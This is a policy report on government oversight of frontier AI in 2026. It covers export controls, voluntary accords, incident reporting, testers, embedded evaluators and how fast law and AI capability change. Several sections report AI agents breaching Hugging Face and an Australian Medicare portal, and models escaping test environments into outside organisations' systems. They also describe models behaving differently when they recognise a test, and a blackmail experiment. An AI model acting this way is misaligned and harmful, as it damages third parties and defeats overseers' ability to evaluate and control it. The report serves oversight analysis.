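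The Pentagon had less success changing what a model would do. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards from its models, and in response Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, pushed to have the company designated a supply-chain risk. The South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026), in *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, reports that Michael still would not let the department use Anthropic's models in October. He objected to what he saw as moral principles built into the software, citing a policy that lets Claude end a conversation with an abusive user. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that he ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

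Within a few months, one department had penalised Anthropic for keeping certain safeguards, and another had suspended its models because different safeguards seemed too weak. In both cases the government could deny Anthropic a customer or permission to sell, but it could not alter the models itself. Anthropic refused to make changes when it stood to lose one very large customer, but made them when its whole business was at stake.

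### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems
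- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others

The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders applies controls "during training and deployment", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It reaches further into the laboratories' work than the June export controls did, but it is voluntary. The signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. The reports go to each company's board, and the text does not require anyone to send them to the government.

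*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), by a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. This is apparently the same accord under another name. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Biden also obtained voluntary safety commitments three years earlier, when models were much weaker. The law firm adds that regular meetings to set common standards could expose the companies to antitrust claims, and that plaintiffs have already sued them for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

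Officials and the signatories agreed on deadlines on 3 December, according to the White House statement that CNA (2026) summarises. Each company was to set up its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it would put the controls into practice by 31 December 2026. It was to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" for its board committee to have met to review compliance by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there were agreed minimum standards to audit against.

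### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October. Despite the name, it deals with AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

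The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. At their first formal meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

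Congress did not create the force or give it powers of its own. That week the force's leaders nevertheless warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or failure to remedy them. They were responding to Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a real government website. Michael took on designing a system for reporting such incidents. Three federal agencies then published practices, also voluntary, for handling incidents during training and testing (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

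These practices come closest to describing how a laboratory should run its internal work. They advise developers to give AI agents as little access as possible and to expect the agents to find weaknesses in their surroundings. They also advise starting or resuming training only once the company's leadership is satisfied with the risks, which leaves the company to decide whether training is safe enough to continue. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) calls the practices the government's first guidance on reducing the risks of AI agents.

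The force must rely on other agencies and existing law to punish a company. Kupor said it would work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* reports that legal experts expect difficulties, because product liability and hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. The Justice Department's own task force will coordinate its investigations and recommend enforcement priorities, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors can deter companies from breaking the law, but they usually act after the harm is done.

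### Access, training and internal use

The Fable 5 case is strong evidence that a state can cut off public access to a frontier model within hours. But the circumstances were favourable, because one American company ran the model as a service it could switch off, and the company complied despite objecting. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, an order to Anthropic would not have recovered the copies people downloaded in the three days after release.

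The government had much less influence over what happened before release. Biden's order covered training but only required reports about it. The voluntary framework of June 2026 allows officials to examine a model shortly before it goes to trusted partners. By then, its developer may have been using it internally for months. The accord covers training, but only through promises by the companies, which will largely check their own compliance.

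Inside Anthropic, the June directive barred only foreign staff from using Mythos 5. If Ball is right that foreigners make up as much as half of the researchers at frontier laboratories, a long ban could have slowed the work badly. But the directive did not tell the remaining staff to stop using the model or training its successors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (2026) that by 19 November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra.

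This does not show whether Washington could have stopped a training run, because it did not try. The administration did not want to slow the industry down. Kupor argued that if America paused, its adversaries would carry on, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The first premise of the successor argument therefore holds for access to a finished model that a compliant company runs on the government's territory, but it remains largely untested for decisions about whether and how to build a model.

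### Power without rules

Critics accept that the government has power over AI companies but object to how it uses that power. The Cato Institute complains that the executive can pull a model from the market without a specific statute, a published reason or a way to appeal. It fears that a president could punish a company for a model he considers "too woke" and cite safety as the reason. It also suspects that companies sign voluntary agreements because officials might otherwise impose open-ended penalties. This kind of informal pressure is known as jawboning.

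The June testing order ruled out mandatory licensing under its own provisions but left the government's other legal powers alone. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence for exports of two AI models. Lutnick's letter of 30 June confirmed that the exports "no longer" needed one. Although the government had told the industry that it was not creating a licensing system, it had one for these two models for almost three weeks.

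An Economist editorial, reprinted by Mint, sympathised with the attempt to regulate AI before a catastrophe but thought the government was making up the rules as it went along. It suspected that officials had used the only tool they had, knowing that a ban on foreigners would amount to a ban on everyone. It wanted elected leaders to decide how much risk to accept and then leave the technical evaluation to industry bodies under government supervision, as in finance and electric power. It warned that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would become very powerful, and the eventual release would be far more disruptive than gradual releases would have been.

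The administration's reasons are mostly about speed and China. Michael told The Information, in *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, that the government would use export controls and other tools against uncooperative companies. According to SBS's account of the interview, he also wants to keep useful technology from adversaries and to respond urgently when a real problem arises. He compared laboratories that ask for stricter regulation to drunk drivers who want someone else to stop the car. In November he promised a public list of the laws that already apply to AI companies. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quotes him as saying that, without a framework people trusted, 535 legislators might write a law that "could kill the industry".

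It is reasonable to defend the first day of the Fable 5 ban as urgent. If officials believed that hundreds of millions of people could suddenly use a powerful hacking tool, they could hardly wait for Congress. But urgency does not explain why they could not publish their reasons afterwards, leaving out any dangerous details. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

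The secrecy also makes the government's control less effective. If the government had published its decision, every developer would have known what kind of jailbreak it considered unacceptable and could have tested for it. Instead, OpenAI and Google could learn from Anthropic's experience that they should stay on good terms with the Commerce Department, but not what to change in their models.

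## Can regulators see what happens inside the laboratories?

A state can't act on frontier AI in time unless it knows what developers are doing. From outside, it can count chips and monitor a site's electricity use. The developer's own computers hold nearly everything else it would want to know, such as what a model learned to do in training, how it behaved in tests and what the staff now use it for. Officials learn these things only if the company tells them or lets an inspector in, or if an employee talks.

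Internal deployment is the hardest thing for regulators to see. Developers test unfinished versions of a model, then use them to write code and run experiments, sometimes without the safeguards in the versions customers use. According to OpenAI's technical report, a highly capable research model that existed only inside the company was responsible for much of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure hacking ability accurately. It still described the model as internal-only when it published the report on 26 August, six weeks after the attack.

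A model may already have helped to build its successor by the time officials see it under the voluntary framework of June 2026. Officials who test only finished models will therefore tend to examine one generation while the developer is building the next.

Outside reviewers can fall behind in the same way. In May, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on the use of the models provided little evidence about the overall risk. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) applies only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos Preview in April.

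### How long the news took

Several incidents in 2026 involved agents, models that carry out a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. The dates roughly show how long outsiders take to hear that something has gone wrong.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed the attack itself; OpenAI confirmed its role by 21 July |
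| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Email to the agency on 10 September; prime minister's office told on 19 September |
| Anthropic models in the systems of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Public disclosure on 30 July |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already gone to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It heard from OpenAI roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. About 700 agents took part, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports. OpenAI's technical report describes earlier signs, with agents communicating with one another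 in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July.

OpenAI took much longer to report the Medicare case. An agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past runs and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public address for security tips, and the agency saw the message the next day. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

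OpenAI's email reached the agency 84 days after the breach. For up to 55 of those days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told the agency. A duty to report known incidents would not have shortened the first period, which may have been about two-thirds of the delay. After the email, the Australian government took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

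Anthropic's disclosure also came late. Its models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed and then entered the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that there were three such organisations and that the tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest tests three to four months afterwards.

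Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there have been. California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, says in its complaint that the company reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides how large the problem is, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified.

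### The government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do most of the government testing of frontier models. The US administration has since renamed the American body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million |
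| Staff | About 100 | Perhaps 30 |
| New money | £120 million announced in October 2026 | A bill would provide $20 million a year |
| Publishes its findings | Yes | Not since June 2026 |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |

The British budget figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, and the British staff figure comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The American staff figure is only an inference from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reports that the British institute has more than three times as many people. The British government also set aside £40 million in its October budget for a unit to investigate rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

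The American centre's funding has not grown in three years. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. By November the centre still had no permanent head, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

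The companies spend far more than this. A developer that just met Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed $1 billion threshold would spend a hundred times the American centre's budget on research in a year. Anthropic and its partner Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into AI safety alone over five years, according to Tom's Guide. The testers also have far less computing power. If an advanced chip costs about $30,000, the centre's whole budget would buy around 330, while developers train frontier models on tens of thousands.

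Both bodies need developers' consent for access. In *Locked Down*, Leicht observes that American officials have no law to rely on. They tell developers they would like to be involved, and the developers agree, partly because they fear something worse if they refuse. Transformer reports that the American centre tested Anthropic's model days before the Fable 5 ban but seems to have had little influence on the decision.

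Even so, a small team of experts can find a lot. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its staff got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The New York Times. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American centre found two unknown security flaws in one of the company's agents in 2025. Lack of skill is evidently not the main problem, at least while the companies cooperate.

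### What a test can miss

A test usually gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the tester may have phrased the request badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool that the model needed. Similarly, testers who fail to break a model's safeguards may not have tried for long enough. If the British team had given up on ChatGPT after an hour, it would have recorded that the safeguards held.

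Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times and sees no misconduct. If the model misbehaved at random in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the true rate is probably below 1 per cent. But if the model misbehaved once in a million runs, the tester would almost certainly see nothing. A company that carried out a billion runs should expect about a thousand incidents, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs.

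That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Test scenarios often look artificial, and the model may have learned in training that good conduct is rewarded in such situations. It could then behave better for an inspector than on an ordinary task, even without anything like a plan to deceive. In the Hugging Face case, recognition led to worse behaviour. The agents in some sense treated a hacking evaluation as a test, since they were trying to get past it, and they attacked a real company in the attempt.

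Tests can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. In July 2025 the British institute criticised much of the research on scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims its developer does not share. It objected to anecdotal evidence, missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretations, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers kept closing off a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. Such a result shows that a model can behave this way, but gives hardly any idea of how often it would. A regulator who relied on tests alone might therefore ban a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

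### The argument from dispersed knowledge

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the Austrian School economist Friedrich Hayek, gives libertarians a better argument here than Smith's rice on the chessboard. Hayek argued that no central planner can collect the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among all the people in it, and much of it concerns particular times and places, goes out of date quickly and does not fit into statistics. He concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions, and that they can learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices.

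The argument applies to AI laboratories. An engineer may sense from experience that a certain kind of training makes models cut corners, but be unable to state a rule. Officials who write a form can ask only about dangers they have thought of, and the model may have changed by the time anyone reads the answers. Even a company's managers may not know what its agents are doing, as OpenAI's did not for weeks after the Medicare breach. If the company cannot tell from its own records, an agency with 30 staff will hardly do better. If the agency then makes every company use the same safety method, nobody will discover that a rival's method works better.

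This is a strong case against letting officials prescribe how to train a model, but a weaker one against making companies disclose what has happened. A regulator does not need to know how to build an agent to ask whether one has entered someone else's computers. Hayek also relied on prices to carry information, but the price of an AI service does not include the harm that a test does to a bystander. He accepted this kind of exception in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he gave factory smoke as an example of a harm that the price mechanism does not deal with.

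Knowledge about frontier AI is also less dispersed than knowledge about an economy. Very few firms are at the frontier, and they keep records of what their agents do. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and an inspector with the right to see those records could have searched them too.

Such records are still hard to interpret. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, analysed the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". OpenAI had also asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its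 agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the signs in May were outside their task.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A law could set a deadline for reporting incidents. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within 15 days of recording it, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. To shorten the delay before a breach is recorded, the law would also have to make developers monitor their agents promptly, since they could otherwise postpone the deadline by not checking.

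On 16 September, OpenAI published its own reporting scheme, under which it aims to disclose some incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, with an initial notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It is sensible to repair a flaw before describing it publicly, but a company could still tell the victim and the government privately on the first day. Stan reports that the system Emil Michael is designing for Washington should bring in early warnings of breaches and jailbreaks. However, the Super Intelligence Force has proposed no law requiring anyone to send them.

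Employees can report what a company leaves out, if they dare. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. A legal channel to a named official would make such disputes matter less, because staff could report a danger without giving trade secrets to anyone who might publish them.

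### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and compare its behavior in tests with its behavior in actual use, which would help with evaluation awareness.

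The two companies then tried to limit what the evaluators could publish. As recently as 5 October, both wanted strict editorial control, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both companies dispute parts of this account. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. That concern is fair, but evaluators may need the same information to judge a risk.

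Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

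Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, which Accenture owns. Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess, according to Tom's Guide.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

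- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but cannot tell the public what it finds about internal-only models.
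- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI says the assessors can see some of the resources its researchers use, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company can often choose which employees the assessors talk to. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In particular, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is a serious omission for internal deployment, where those rules are often the only ones that apply.

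The arrangements are still an advance, because METR can now publish findings that Anthropic doesn't welcome. When METR examined several developers' strongest internal models by agreement earlier in 2026, each developer approved which non-public facts could be published, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But METR reports to the public and the company, and the arrangements don't give government officials the right to see what METR sees.

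### Resident inspectors

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* thinks the comparison is unfavourable to the company, because large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while six people can hardly keep up with a frontier laboratory's output. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power stations.

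A greater difference is that bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for the state. A bank does not select its examiners, negotiate which employees they may meet or end their visit after four months. Rotation makes inspectors less likely to grow too close to the people they inspect. There are so few frontier developers that a government could staff a permanent team for each, at a small cost compared with the companies' own spending. It would have trouble recruiting, because the laboratories pay far more, and its inspectors would have to guard secrets that foreign spies want.

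Inspectors would also have no measure of alignment comparable to bank capital, which examiners can check against a legal minimum. AVERI, an auditing organisation founded in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has proposed four levels of assurance for frontier developers and argues that credible audits need deep access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A legislature could require developers to meet a given level. Officials would then have a right to information that developers now share voluntarily, although neither officials nor developers would yet know how to interpret all of it.

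## Can law keep pace with AI development?

A government that knew what was happening inside every AI laboratory would still need legal powers to act on the information, and new powers often take years to pass. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which is known as the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor who edited *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, described two causes. Legislators write laws as if current technology will stay the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower.

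David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. A faster legislature would help with the pacing problem but not with Collingridge's dilemma, because it would still be regulating effects that nobody understood yet.

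Winter and Bullock think AI is unusually hard for law to keep pace with, because developers may not know what their own models can do and because people find exponential growth hard to take seriously. For example, the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year.

### How long a law takes

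The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, is the most ambitious AI law so far and also one of the slowest.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
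| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems begin (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Commission's proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as marking exams or choosing job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI. Parliament and the member states worked out those rules during the negotiations, largely after ChatGPT appeared. A quicker procedure might have produced a law without them.

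The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American officials who suspended Fable 5, the Commission has a statute that sets out when it may act. But the Act exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has limited power over internal deployment.

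European legislators postponed the high-risk duties with a law called the Digital Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to begin, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission had proposed the delay the previous November, when the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The EU took more than five years to make its rules for general-purpose models enforceable and only about eight months to postpone the high-risk duties, though changing a date is much simpler than writing a code of conduct for a new industry.

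American states have moved faster. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

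SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, so California's legislators had acted quickly enough. But they had a different kind of accident in mind, and the law probably would not have helped. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception of the developer that materially increases such a risk. An agent that copies some files and hurts nobody seems to fall outside that definition.

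Requirements for independent audits are also developing slowly in state laws and in Congress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The state laws may not last, however, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### How fast AI improves

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

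To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b describes how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

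*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

METR first calculated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, partly because the choice of tasks changed. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, so the measured growth between them was faster.

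The measure has since become less reliable for the most capable models. METR can tell how far a model's ability extends only if the model fails some tasks. Opus 4.6 solved so many of the hardest ones that METR's confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

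METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

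Critics think the horizon makes AI look more capable than it is. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that software tasks do not measure general intelligence. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizon with records of real work inside AI companies. He finds that models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's results are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

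These are good reasons to distrust the level of the horizon, but a legislator also needs to know how fast it is rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46 per cent in October. If METR's curve fits these tasks too, with b equal to 1 and three hours as the typical length, the horizon rose from about 54 minutes to two and a half hours, doubling every four to five months. Naam looks at 80 per cent success instead, and finds that OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. AI may be improving quickly at tasks it sometimes completes while remaining unreliable at nearly everything except short tasks.

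AI development may also be speeding up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can hardly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

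### Comparing the two speeds

If the horizon doubles every d months and a law takes T months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) while legislators work.

| Law-making period | Months | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to taking effect | 22 | 9 times | 45 times |
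| One two-year Congress | 24 | 11 times | 64 times |

The AI Act took about 63 months from proposal to enforcement. Over that period, even the slower rate gives a factor of about 500. The four-month rate would give a far larger factor, but nobody claims it held for the whole period.

Suppose Congress starts work on a bill when the best model can do a task that takes a person one day. If the bill takes two years and the faster trend continues, it will become law when models can do tasks that take a person about 64 working days, or three months. Its sponsors would have to plan from the start for a model that could carry out a small project by itself.

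However, the amount of progress behind a 64-fold increase depends on where it starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were nearly equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

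Legislators do not need to rewrite a rule each time AI capability doubles. A duty to tell people that an AI agent has entered their computers makes as much sense for an agent that can do month-long tasks as for one that can do only hour-long tasks. California relies in its lawsuit against OpenAI on public nuisance, a doctrine that English courts developed centuries before computers existed.

Rules that name a particular technology become outdated much faster. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, with which Congress tried to regulate home taping just before personal computers replaced it. The Act required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties and build in a limit on copying. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that it did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, because the Rio copied music from a computer's hard drive and the Act did not treat a computer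 as an audio recorder. Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly.

### The Congress elected in November 2026

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, wants much stricter regulation but doubts that the new Congress can pass it. He says Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. But a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump opposes binding rules. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

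If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need the votes of four Republican senators to pass. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably win four Republican senators, since Josh Hawley and several others have pressed for action on AI, and four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks overriding a veto would be very hard unless Congress weakened the bill until it did little good.

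Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence also has little chance of becoming law before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless he changes his mind. He has promised only to encourage superintelligence. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027.

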